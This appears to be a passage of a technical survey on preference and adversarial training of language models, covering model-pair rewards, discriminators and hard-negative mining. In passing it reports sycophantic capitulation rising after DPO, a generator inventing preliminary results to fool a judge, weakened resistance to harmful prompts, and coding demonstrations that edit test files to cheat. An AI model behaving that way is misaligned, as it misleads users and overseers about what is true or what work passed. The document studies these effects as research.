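The same pattern appears in less visible traits. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model drops a correct answer after the user objects to it. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Training on the size-ordered pairs alone gave 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that Qwen3 0.6B's responses became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

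The larger Qwen model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, so under the density ratio, giving in adds ln 22.5, or about 3.1 points, to the reward. Across 15 pairs of generators, the logarithm of this ratio explained 76% of the variation in how often the students gave in. Hardly any of the training data showed the behavior. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. SFT on the preferred responses caused less than half the increase that DPO did, so much of DPO's effect came from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses.

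Geng and colleagues saw a possible case in their own safety tests. Qwen 3B is easier to trick into harmful answers than Qwen 1.5B, and training on that pair lowered the student's resistance to such tricks from 90.1 to 74.7. The difference between the teachers explains only part of this drop, because training on the Llama 3B and 1B pair also lowered the student's resistance, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B resists better than Llama 1B. The researchers suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, caused some of the loss.

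Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that such differences are a general problem when one fixed pair of models writes all the data. Suppose the preferred model uses a surface feature in a share p of its responses and the rejected model in a share p′. A classifier that looks only at this feature then picks the preferred response with accuracy

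1/2 + |p − p′|/2.

If one model puts key terms in bold in 70% of answers and the other in 30%, a reward model can reach 70% accuracy from bold type alone. More pairs from the same two models do not reduce this figure, because the difference between their rates stays the same. With many generators, a model that often uses bold type sometimes writes the preferred response and sometimes the negative, so the differences partly cancel.

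They tested this on prompts from the OLMo 2 preference data. Training on the original responses, which came from many models and were labeled by a judge, raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student's score by 4.80 points on four benchmarks. Training on responses from a single pair of models, ordered by size, lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Across their experiments, students in training ordered the single-pair data correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the original data, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, length often revealed which response came from the larger model, since that model wrote the longer one more than 80% of the time. Length did not reveal this in the OLMo pairs, which also did poorly. On grade-school math problems, a classifier that saw only formatting could tell the two models' responses apart fairly well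 for one OLMo pair and perfectly for another pair of models.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who also trained an OLMo 2 student, with 7 billion parameters. Preferring Qwen 3B responses over 1.5B responses raised its score from 50.0 to 55.0, and the original OLMo 2 data raised it to 54.8. The choice of pairs may explain the difference. In Geng and colleagues' Qwen data, the negatives were slightly longer than the preferred responses, perhaps because small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, so the student could not improve just by writing more. Curci and colleagues also took some of their negatives from Gemma 2 9B, which is far stronger than a 1-billion-parameter student. In the 21 Qwen datasets, harm occurred only with negatives stronger than the student.

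Adding generators without adding a judge helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and took the two responses in each pair from models in different tiers. Compared with using single pairs of models, this raised the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one student, from 0.82 to 2.00 for a second and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third, but lowered it slightly for a fourth. All four stayed well below the results with judged data. The Olmo 3 developers limited length differences directly in the chat portion of their data by keeping only pairs whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens.

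### Explicit rewards from stronger and weaker models

Model size was used as a label before DPO, first to train an ordinary reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) describes sampling responses from LLaMA models of several sizes, with more or fewer examples of good behavior in the prompt. It assumes that larger models and longer prompts produce better responses. The reward model trained on the 13,000 comparisons left after filtering guided both the generation of new demonstrations and later reinforcement learning. Changing the prompt varies a generator's strength while keeping the model the same, which should leave fewer differences in style.

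Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, skipped training and computed a reward directly from two existing models:

r(x, y) = log π_strong(y|x) − log π_weak(y|x).

The reward from a pair of models is the ideal score log(μ/ν), with the strong model as the demonstrator and the weak one as the generator. The experiment covered 221 pairs from the Llama 8B and Mistral 7B families, and compared each pair's gap on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, with the accuracy of its reward on RewardBench. Pairs with wider gaps tended to have more accurate rewards. When the gap was near zero, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

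Part of this correlation may be automatic. The 221 pairs consist of 100 Llama pairs (10 × 10) and 121 Mistral pairs (11 × 11), which suggests that the researchers tried every model in both roles. If so, some pairs had the same model in both roles, which would give chance accuracy. Swapping the two models also reverses every ranking, so a pair with 75% accuracy would appear again with the opposite gap and 25% accuracy.

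A narrower comparison avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues took models trained by DPO over several rounds, kept the strong model fixed and varied the weak one. For a reward of this form, the best choice of weak model was the untuned base model, the weakest generator available. DPO's theory suggests using the model from the previous round instead, since that was the reference during training.

That does not settle how large the gap should be when a reward model is trained on samples. The main dangers of a weak generator are that the reward model stops learning on easy pairs or misestimates a large ratio from too few examples. Both arise only in training, so they do not affect the score used by Xu and colleagues, which is computed directly from the two models' probabilities. Their best strong models had also been through preference training, so the reward draws indirectly on preference labels.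 A developer who has only demonstrations could use an SFT model as the strong one and its base model as the weak one, which would give the score that Sun and van der Schaar computed directly for the Harmless task.

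## Discriminators trained while the generator improves

In most of the experiments so far, the negatives stayed fixed throughout training or changed only a few times. Adversarial training replaces them at every step. The language model being trained is the generator, and its reward is the discriminator's score. The discriminator keeps learning to tell the model's latest responses from the demonstrations. This is easy at first, but if training goes well, the responses end up nearly as good as the demonstrations. One run can therefore show whether the discriminator still learns anything from negatives this strong.

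### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach, under the name Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), to train models that reason before they answer. The demonstrations are final answers without reasoning, so the generator has to find its own way of reaching them.

For each prompt, the generator makes several attempts, usually eight, each with some reasoning and a final answer. The discriminator, called the judge, is a separate language model. It sees the prompt and one final answer, but not the reasoning, and must reply with a single token, A for a demonstration or B for a generated answer. The probability of A is the reward. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of zero and is not used to train the judge. The generator learns by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that subtracts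 the average reward for the prompt's attempts from each attempt's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards, and makes attempts with positive results more likely. The judge trains on the generated answers and the matching demonstrations with the classifier loss.

Using the probability D as the reward keeps it between 0 and 1, whereas the logit that Sun and van der Schaar used is unbounded. Suppose seven attempts have probabilities spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and an eighth has a probability of one in a million, or a logit of −13.8. With D as the reward, the best and worst of the seven are about 1.9 standard deviations apart after GRPO's rescaling. With the logit, they are only 0.4 apart, because the eighth attempt inflates the standard deviation.

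A judge that learns too fast can hinder the generator, because if every attempt is obviously generated, the scores may barely distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Bou and colleagues therefore skip the judge's update when a running average of its accuracy exceeds 0.90 for multiplication or 0.75 for the other tasks. They measure accuracy on each new batch before the judge trains on it. After 20 or 50 skips in a row, they update the judge anyway so that it doesn't fall too far behind the generator. *RNN-based Generative Model for Fine-Grained Sketching* (2019) had already described a drawing network whose discriminator skipped most of its updates early in training and fewer later. Bou and colleagues did not isolate how much skipping updates contributed to their results.

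### Three tasks with known answers

A program can check the answers to three of the tasks. RAL never used these checkers in training, so the researchers could compare it with training the generator directly on the checker's output, which is the exact reward. One task is to multiply two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, the generator writes an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number and uses each given integer once. In the chemistry task, it converts a molecule's structure, written as a line of text, into a molecular formula.

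| Task | Generator size | Exact reward | SFT | RAL, judge of the same size | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6B | 0.938 | 0.005 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7B | 0.858 | 0.449 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) |
| Molecular formulas | 8B | 0.679 | 0.945 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32B) |

Larger judges gave better results on every task, and with them RAL matched or beat the exact reward. The 4B judge's lead on multiplication is within the margin of error. The researchers trained RAL for longer than the baselines to see whether it would catch up. The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards and appear to include a credit of 0.2 for a readable but wrong solution, so the share of puzzles solved is probably somewhat lower.

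On multiplication, the SFT model learned to state the product without any working, while RAL's generator could reason first, so SFT's score of 0.005 is not evidence that a model needs negatives. In chemistry, where working seems to matter less, SFT did best.

RAL may beat the exact reward in chemistry because a judge can score some wrong answers above others. If the generator is right 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail on 43% of prompts, and the exact reward then gives it nothing to learn from. But the exact-reward baseline may also be unreliable. In another run, Bou and colleagues multiplied the exact reward by the score of an 8B judge. The right answers to one prompt are nearly always the same text, so they get the same score, and GRPO's rescaling removes this common factor. The two rewards should therefore be almost equivalent, but the multiplied reward reached 0.776 and the exact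 reward 0.679. Such a large gap suggests that chance variation between training runs matters here, and the reported margins of error seem to reflect only the number of test questions.

Except in chemistry, the judges also had information beyond the demonstrations. The multiplication judge's instructions describe option A as the exact product, and the Countdown-Code judge's instructions list the rules for a valid solution. The chemistry judge had to learn from examples what distinguished the two sides.

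### Why a judge near chance can still rank answers

As the multiplication generator improved, the judge's accuracy fell toward 0.5, or chance, but it still tended to give higher scores to answers closer to the true product. To see how both can hold, suppose the generator gives the right product in a fraction p of its attempts. The right answer then has probability 1 among demonstrations and p among generated answers, so its ideal score under the formula D = μ/(μ + ν) is 1/(1 + p). A wrong answer never appears among demonstrations, so its ideal score is 0.

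Accuracy is the fraction of answers whose source the judge identifies correctly. Even an ideal judge can't tell a correct generated answer from the demonstration, because they are the same number. When half the answers are demonstrations and half are generated, the judge does best by labeling every right answer a demonstration and every wrong one generated. Its accuracy is then 1 − p/2, where p is the fraction of generated answers that are correct.

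| Share of generated answers that are right | Ideal score of a right answer | Ideal score of a wrong answer | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.950 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 0.86 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.570 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.525 |

So if a generator is right 95% of the time, a judge that could multiply perfectly would be barely better than chance at telling the generator's answers from demonstrations. The judge would still separate right answers from wrong ones completely, scoring them about 0.51 and 0. After GRPO's rescaling, these scores have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0, so on a task with a single right answer, the ideal judge can replace the checker however good the generator becomes.

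A copy of the demonstration is the extreme case of a near-expert negative, and it does little harm here. Copies lower the right answer's score from 1 toward 0.5 but cannot push it below 0.5, because the demonstrations raise the score of the same text at least as often. The false negatives in the earlier worked example did more damage because they were better than the demonstrations, so training on them taught the wrong order. Near-expert negatives do, however, give the judge less to learn from. At p = 0.95, a batch with 128 generated answers contains only about six wrong ones, and the judge has to recognize them to learn anything further. This is probably why the judge's size matters. With a 0.6B judge the generator reached about 86%, while with a 4B judge it kept improving to 95%, when most of the negatives were copies.

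An ideal judge would score every wrong answer zero, however large the error. Part of the correlation between score and error size comes from the difference between right answers, whose error is zero, and wrong ones. The rest presumably comes from the judge's limitations. It has to score an answer immediately, without working out the product, but it may be able to check the number of digits, the first few digits and the last one. For example, the product of 4,137 and 2,856 is 11,815,272. An answer of 11,815,372 passes all these checks, while 1,181,527 fails on length and on the last digit. A judge like this would mostly give higher scores to answers with smaller errors, which could help a generator that is still rarely right.

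By the same formula, an ideal judge on a task with one right answer exceeds an accuracy of 0.90 only while the generator is right less than 20% of the time, and 0.75 only while the generator is right less than half the time. The accuracy rule therefore limits the judge mostly while the negatives are easy.

In Countdown-Code, the judge's accuracy stayed above chance. A puzzle can have several correct expressions, and GPT-5.5 wrote all the demonstrations, so the judge could also learn which expressions GPT-5.5 tends to choose. This is the authorship problem from the GPT-4 experiments, but here it was evidently mild enough for the generator to keep improving.

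### Text with many acceptable versions

Bou and colleagues also trained a generator to write research abstracts. The demonstrations were all biomedical, but the instructions did not mention the field. With a 14B judge trained alongside it, the generator learned to write almost only biomedical abstracts, which stayed about as varied as at the start. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was used as a fixed judge instead, 125 of 128 abstracts at the end were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. Haiku's instructions named the field, and it was given a real abstract next to each generated one, but it had never been trained on either kind. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from updating the judge during the run.

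Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained open models to imitate GPT-5's chat responses. In one version, they fine-tuned the student on GPT-5's responses, trained a discriminator on the fine-tuned student's outputs, and then kept the discriminator fixed. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5's averaged 329. This matches what Wiliński and colleagues saw with their fixed discriminator. When Ye, Dong and colleagues kept training the discriminator, the student remained stable for thousands of steps, though its responses still grew longer. The 14B student's responses averaged 439 tokens after adversarial training, up from 322 before it.

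For their hardest test, Bou and colleagues used about 20,000 titles and abstracts of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The generator was a 32B model and the judge a 235B model. Evaluators then saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and had to identify the generated one.

| Generator | Five language models fooled | Biomedical experts fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Before RAL | at most 0.04 | 0.44 |
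| SFT | 0.04 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| After RAL | 0.35 | 0.55 |

RAL clearly made the abstracts harder to recognize as generated, but it may not have made them better. The untrained 32B model fooled the experts more often than three much stronger models did, which would be odd if the test measured quality. The trained generator also learned to cite encouraging preliminary results, which it must have invented because it was given only the title. Real applicants often report such results, and a judge that sees only the text can't tell whether an experiment took place.

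### Negatives that have passed a correctness check

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined a discriminator with a checker. Their method, VARL, uses the reward

R(x, y) = c(y) · D(φ(y), x),

where c(y) is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and φ(y) stands for the features of the answer that the discriminator receives. A wrong answer earns nothing whatever its score, so they left wrong answers out of the discriminator's training. The discriminator then cannot lower its loss by spotting mistakes and has to find other ways in which the model's correct answers differ from human ones. RAL's judge, in contrast, depends on the wrong answers, since it has no other way of learning what makes an answer correct.

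The choice of φ gives the developer some control over which surface features the discriminator can use. For story writing, another language model summarized each story's plot, style and tone, and the discriminator received only this summary. When it received the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories swung up and down during training. For code, φ removed only the generator's reasoning.

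The clearest results are on bug fixing, where the demonstrations were human fixes to 22,000 faulty Python programs. VARL raised the share of fixes that passed all tests from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as human ones. Reinforcement learning with the checker alone was about as accurate, but the trained model often rewrote the program from scratch.

Damani and colleagues also tried the discriminator's score as the only reward, with no correctness filter on its negatives. Edits stayed small, but accuracy did not improve. If half of the generated fixes pass, a discriminator could identify the source of a fix 75% of the time from correctness alone, so correctness would have been a useful signal. But the size of an edit can be found by comparing the two programs, while judging correctness requires working out what the code does on tests that the discriminator isn't given. As in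 the worked example with two features, the easier feature can account for most of the gradient. This run does not show how much the filter contributes to VARL, because it also removed the checker from the reward.

### Why the discriminator was enough in one study

Bou and colleagues attribute RAL's success largely to bigger judges and longer training, but judge size cannot be the whole explanation. Damani and colleagues always used a discriminator of the same size as the generator, and on Countdown-Code, training on the discriminator's score alone brought no meaningful gain in accuracy. On the same kind of task, RAL scored 0.718 even with a 1.7B judge, which was no larger than its generator, compared with 0.449 for SFT.

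Training time is a strong candidate for explaining the difference in results. Damani and colleagues made one pass through 15,000 puzzles, or about 117 steps of 128 puzzles each, and trained only the discriminator for the first 20 steps. RAL with the 32B judge needed about 4,000 steps of 64 puzzles each to overtake the exact reward, which is roughly 17 times as many puzzles. RAL might also have looked ineffective if it had been compared at 117 steps.

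The two discriminators also received different information. RAL's was given the bare expression, a note on whether the generator had changed the test file, and the rules of the puzzle. Damani and colleagues gave theirs both complete files and added a new classification layer to the language model, so it had to learn from examples which features mattered, and it had more surface features available to it. About 10% of their demonstrations cheated by changing the test file, which made the demonstrations a less reliable guide to correctness. Bou and colleagues also used a newer generation of models.

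Bug fixing is harder for a discriminator than any of RAL's three checkable tasks. A bug can be fixed correctly in many ways, each with room for habits of style. A product or a molecular formula leaves almost no room for style, so once the generator gets the format right, correctness is almost the only difference left between its answers and the demonstrations. Neither group tested whether a much larger discriminator and several thousand training steps could improve accuracy on bug fixing.

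### Letting the critic declare a tie

Near-equal pairs are a particular problem when the reward is a verdict rather than a probability. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier* that once the generator matches the expert, a critic that sees one answer at a time can only guess, so the generator's reward becomes random. RAL avoids this by rewarding the generator with the judge's probability, which is easy to read off because the judge replies immediately. In Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, the critic reasons at length before it decides, so the generator has to learn from the verdict.

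Their solution is to show the critic the expert's answer and the generated one together and allow a tie as its answer. On math problems, the critic receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward when the critic's chance of picking correctly is below 55%. The generator, which is the same language model as the critic, receives 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

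On DeepMath, a set of varied math problems, a 1.5B model reached 41.3% accuracy with the full method. Accuracy was 38.6% without the tie option and 36.9% with a critic that was given only one answer at a time. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.9 points, so the benefit of ties is plausible but not firmly established.

A tie can also mean that the critic cannot find the mistake. After about 150 steps, about 70% of its verdicts were ties, although the trained model solved only 41% of the held-out problems. Unless the training problems were much easier than the held-out ones, many of the ties must have involved wrong answers. A version of the critic that did not reason before deciding called every pair a tie, and the generator stopped learning.

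The results also suggest that the critic needs to be able to check the answers. In a puzzle where four numbers have to make 24, checking is much easier than solving, and RARO reached 54.4%, close to the 57.7% reached with the exact reward. On DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem, the gap was wider. RARO reached 41.3% against 50.9% for the 1.5B model, and 57.5% against 66.2% for a 7B model. The critic and the generator are the same model, so the critic has no extra ability to help it find the remaining mistakes.

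### Starting with easier or harder negatives

Ye and colleagues came closest to testing how hard the first negatives should be. Before adversarial training, they normally fine-tune the student on GPT-5's responses for one epoch while the discriminator trains on the student's changing outputs. In experiments with a 7B student, they removed parts of this preparation. GPT-4o scored the results on a set of chat prompts and three other test sets.

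| Student at the start | Discriminator at the start | Chat prompts | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Trained during fine-tuning | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Not fine-tuned | Untrained | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Fine-tuned | Untrained | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Fine-tuned, no adversarial training | None | 49.2 | 48.3 |

Skipping all the preparation lowered the score by 1.1 points on chat prompts and by 0.3 on the other sets. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to the early negatives, which were too easy for the discriminator to recognize. But this run also lacked the student's epoch of imitation and the discriminator's head start, so easy negatives are only one possible cause.

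The two runs with an untrained discriminator suggest the opposite. The fine-tuned student supplied harder negatives from the start, but it finished with lower scores than the student without fine-tuning, and slightly lower scores than fine-tuning alone. Hard negatives seem to have helped only when the discriminator had already been trained on easier ones. This evidence comes from only one student, and the differences are fairly small. *TAD* (2026), which applies a related method to robots, also does not train the discriminator separately beforehand, and cautions that this affects how to interpret the discriminator's early success at telling demonstrations from generated samples.

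Ye and colleagues' results on discriminator size conflict with RAL's. When they replaced a 3B discriminator with a 7B one for a 3B student, the chat score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. For a 7B student, going from a 7B to a 14B discriminator changed the score from 50.8 to 50.5. They conclude that the two models should be similar in strength. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. In open-ended chat, a larger discriminator can get better at recognizing GPT-5's style, which does little to help the student improve. In multiplication, a discriminator's greater ability mainly helps it find wrong answers. Bou and colleagues used only one size of judge for the grant abstracts, so they did not test whether their finding extends to open-ended text.

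None of these studies varied the strength of the negatives while holding everything else fixed. In RAL, the negatives got better as training went on, but the judge had also been trained on more data. Larger judges also produced better generators and so were trained against harder negatives, which complicates any comparison of how well the scores of different-sized judges tracked errors. Several of the methods also train the discriminator on old outputs, a practice related to *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), so the negatives at any step vary in strength. A direct test would save copies of the multiplication generator when it is right 20%, 50% and 90% of the time, train a new judge on the same number of answers from each copy, and compare how well the three judges rank the same set of answers.

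## Choosing the hardest negatives among many samples

The experiments so far mostly changed which model wrote the negatives. But one model's responses to a single prompt also vary in quality, so a developer can keep the same model, sample many responses and train on only the most useful ones. The log-sum-exp loss in the Mistral experiments also gave more weight to likelier negatives, but there were at most four per prompt, which left little room for selection.

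Researchers call this mining, and it usually takes four steps:

1. Sample N responses to the prompt.
2. Score them with the current reward model or a separate one.
3. Discard suspected false negatives, for example responses whose final answer is right.
4. Select one or more of the rest, by highest score or some other rule, and pair them with the demonstration.

### Eight samples for one prompt

Suppose the prompt asks for the price of an $80 shirt after a 25% discount and 10% sales tax. The demonstration subtracts $20, adds $6 in tax and gets $66, and the reward model scores it 3.0. The table shows eight samples, each paired with the demonstration, and each pair's weight in the gradient of the pairwise loss.

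| Response | Answer | Score | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and checks the result | $66 | 3.4 | −0.4 | 0.60 |
| Correct, in one line | $66 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Merges the percentages into a 15% discount | $68 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Forgets the tax | $60 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| Takes off $25 instead of 25% | $60.50 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| Adds tax to the discount and stops | $22 | −0.8 | 3.8 | 0.02 |
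| Breaks off early | None | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.007 |
| Repeats the question | None | −4.0 | 7.0 | 0.0009 |

The lowest-scoring sample would teach the reward model not to reward repetition, but the model already scores repetition low, so the pair has almost no weight. The pair with the highest-scoring wrong answer, $68, has about 340 times as much. That answer reads much like the demonstration, so the reward model has to learn that successive percentages can't simply be added. A middle choice, such as the answer without tax, has about half the weight of the $68 pair and teaches the model to check for a missing step, which is easier to learn.

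If the developer skips the third step and uses the highest-scoring sample as the negative, that negative is a correct answer. It gets the largest weight and trains the reward model to penalize checking one's work.

### Training a model to write plausible wrong answers

A developer can pick mistakes like the $68 answer out of ordinary samples when such mistakes are common. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) describes selecting wrong solutions that are close to a good one and that the model was confident in. Finding such mistakes takes many samples when they are rare. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, instead trained a model to write them.

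They first trained a reward model to score correct solutions to math problems above incorrect ones. Then they trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct by reinforcement learning to write wrong solutions that this reward model would score highly. A response earned

- −1 if it broke the format rules, for example by leaving out the final answer;
- λ₂c if the format was good and the answer right;
- 1 + λ₁s + λ₂c if the format was good and the answer wrong.

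Here s is the reward model's score and c is another language model's rating of the reasoning, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed. Without the format rules, the model could earn the reward for a wrong answer by giving no answer.

Di and colleagues tested these plausible negatives on three models that had already been through reinforcement learning on math problems. They ran DPO with each model's own correct solutions as the preferred responses. For comparison, they took negatives from rejection sampling, which keeps any sample with a wrong final answer, and from another model trained to write negatives with only a language model judging their quality. The table gives averages over seven tests, five in mathematics and two in science. (The averages printed in the paper are lower because they divide each total by eight.)

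| Model | Before any training | After reinforcement learning | DPO, rejection sampling | DPO, LLM judge | DPO, plausible negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.32 | 45.06 | 44.41 | 44.21 | 45.59 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.15 | 36.73 | 32.32 | 36.55 | 37.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.52 | 28.03 | 27.44 | 25.67 | 28.31 |

Plausible negatives gave the best results for all three models, while the other two kinds left every model worse than it was without DPO. But plausible negatives improved on reinforcement learning alone by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The abstract's figure of 2.03% matches the gain over a different baseline, which used wrong solutions as SFT data.

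Even these small gains depend on single tests. On Qwen 7B, the gain comes entirely from the science questions in ARC, and the average of the other six tests fell slightly. On Llama, rejection sampling beats plausible negatives when GPQA is excluded. GPQA is a four-option science test on which rejection sampling scored 21%, worse than guessing. Llama also gained least, perhaps because a Qwen model wrote its negatives, so DPO could distinguish positives from negatives by which model wrote them.

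The reward model scored the plausible negatives nearly as high as correct solutions. This is weak evidence of plausibility, since the generator had been trained to raise that score. A separate language model's classification of the errors by type is somewhat better evidence. Plausible negatives mostly contained false facts or misapplied theorems within otherwise coherent reasoning, while logical errors were the most common type in negatives from rejection sampling.

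Di and colleagues also removed parts of the reward, this time running DPO directly on Qwen 7B Instruct. With the full reward, the average on the five math tests rose from 33.28 to 34.53. Without the reward model's score, the average was 32.32, so negatives that were wrong but less convincing did not help. Without the requirement that the answer be wrong, the average was 26.99. The generator could then earn its reward with correct solutions, and DPO would have trained the model to avoid them. Removing this requirement lowered the average by 7.54 points, about six times the 1.25 points gained with the full reward.

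### Which point of the score distribution to use

Many tasks have no answer that can be checked, so a reward model scores the responses instead. The usual practice for DPO is to sample several responses per prompt and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that this works less well when there are many samples. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 45.23% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.88% with 20, 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400.

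They then chose responses by where each one's score fell among all the scores for a prompt. The results below use 400 samples, with the highest-scoring one always used as the preferred response. This part of their experiment is closest to training on demonstrations, where a developer can choose only the negative.

| Score of the negative | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of all | 42.01 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.09 |
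| One standard deviation below | 48.27 |
| Mean | 48.21 |
| One standard deviation above | 42.32 |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.42 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend negatives that score two standard deviations below the mean, but negatives anywhere from there up to the mean did about equally well. Hard negatives from the top of the score range did much worse. A small difference in score may be a poor guide to which response is better, and DPO barely lowered its loss on those pairs.

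The drop at the bottom is surprisingly steep. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the lowest of 400 would average about three standard deviations below the mean, so going one standard deviation lower reduced the result by seven points. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the best–worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best results. The lowest-scoring samples may also be a different kind of response, like the one in the shirt example that repeats the question.

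As a simple remedy, they use the worst of five samples as the negative and the best of all the samples as the preferred response. In a normal distribution, the worst of five averages 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, well within the range where the table's values change little. This also fits the results of Pan and colleagues, who ranked only five responses per prompt and saw small gains from using the worst.

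### Pairing the best with the worst to train a reward model

Best–worst pairs worked well in *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024), which trains an explicit reward model. For each new prompt, a preference model trained on human labels compares 64 samples from an SFT model in a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst. A new reward model then trains on equal numbers of human-labeled and best–worst pairs.

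The table shows results on summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy is agreement with held-out human labels. The win rate compares the reward model's pick from 64 samples with a single sample, as judged by a separate model trained on human preferences.

| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Plus pairs of two samples, ranked by the preference model | 70.2 | 85.0 |
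| Plus best of 64 over a random sample | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Plus best of 64 over worst of 64 | 72.5 | 90.4 |

The last two rows differ only in the negative, and the easier negative did three points better on both measures. Unlike most experiments on this question, this one measures how well a reward ranks responses, and its results favor easy negatives over typical ones.

Pace and colleagues attribute the result to label noise. Suppose the preference model's estimate of the probability that one response beats another is never off by more than ε. As N grows, the selected pair has an estimated probability at least as high as any other pair's. The estimates for the selected pair and for the truly clearest pair can each be off by ε. So if some pair has a certain winner, the selected pair is in the right order with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or 80% when ε = 0.1. Pairs closer in quality have no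 such guarantee.

The two groups' advice conflicts less than it seems, because the worst of 64 samples from a normal distribution lies about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, close to the point that Xiao and colleagues prefer. This explains at most part of the difference, since their results had already dropped at 60 samples. Half of the training pairs in *West-of-N* also came from human labelers, who could order some close pairs correctly, while every pair in the DPO experiments was extreme. In addition, the preference model in *West-of-N* agreed with held-out labels only 72.5% of the time on this task, so avoiding close pairs could help it more.

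Neither group tried the other's setting. Together, their results favor negatives that score low enough to be reliably worse than the preferred response but are not the worst of several hundred samples.

### Near misses on questions with known answers

Hard negatives look better when an answer key identifies the wrong responses. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of Mistral 7B on right answers to multiple-choice science questions and another on wrong ones. They scored each option by its log-likelihood under the first copy minus that under the second. This difference has the same form as the ideal score log(μ/ν).

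Accuracy on ARC was 60.0% for the base model, 66.3% for a copy trained on right answers alone, and 81.2% for the difference between that copy and one trained on wrong answers. The wrong answers were near misses, taken from the other options for the same question. For "Which substance is a compound?", the right answer is table salt and a near miss is salt water. Wrong answers taken from other science questions helped less. Even phrases from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano", brought accuracy to about 70% when used as wrong answers.

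Most of the gain came from a few hundred wrong answers, and going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the base model already knew the answers and that training on wrong examples made this knowledge usable. But the copy trained on wrong options may also have learned how test writers phrase them. This is a greater concern on HellaSwag because a language model wrote that test's wrong options. Accuracy there rose from 84.7% to 96.3%. The method only ranks given options, so the results may not carry over to free-form responses.

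*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) uses wrong answers to score the individual steps of a solution. A step's reward is the increase it causes in the log-probability of the right answer, minus the average increase it causes for M wrong answers. Suppose a step in the shirt problem raises the probability of $66, the right answer, from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of $68 from 0.3 to 0.1. If $68 is the only wrong answer used, the reward is ln 3 − (−ln 3), or about 2.2. A step that doubles both probabilities gets a reward of zero.

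The method normally samples four wrong answers from the model. If the model keeps solving an easy problem correctly, the method creates wrong answers with simple edits, such as changing a sign. A reward model trained on the method's step scores chose among eight solutions to each problem in MATH500, and 50.4% of its choices were right, compared with 41.6% without the wrong-answer term.

The number of wrong answers mattered much less. Using one gave the highest accuracy on MATH500, but the results for one, two and four were within a few points of one another on all the tests. The researchers suggest that a single wrong answer is the hardest one and that adding others dilutes it. But they describe sampling wrong answers, not ranking them by difficulty. A single random answer should be no harder on average than a set of four, so the differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

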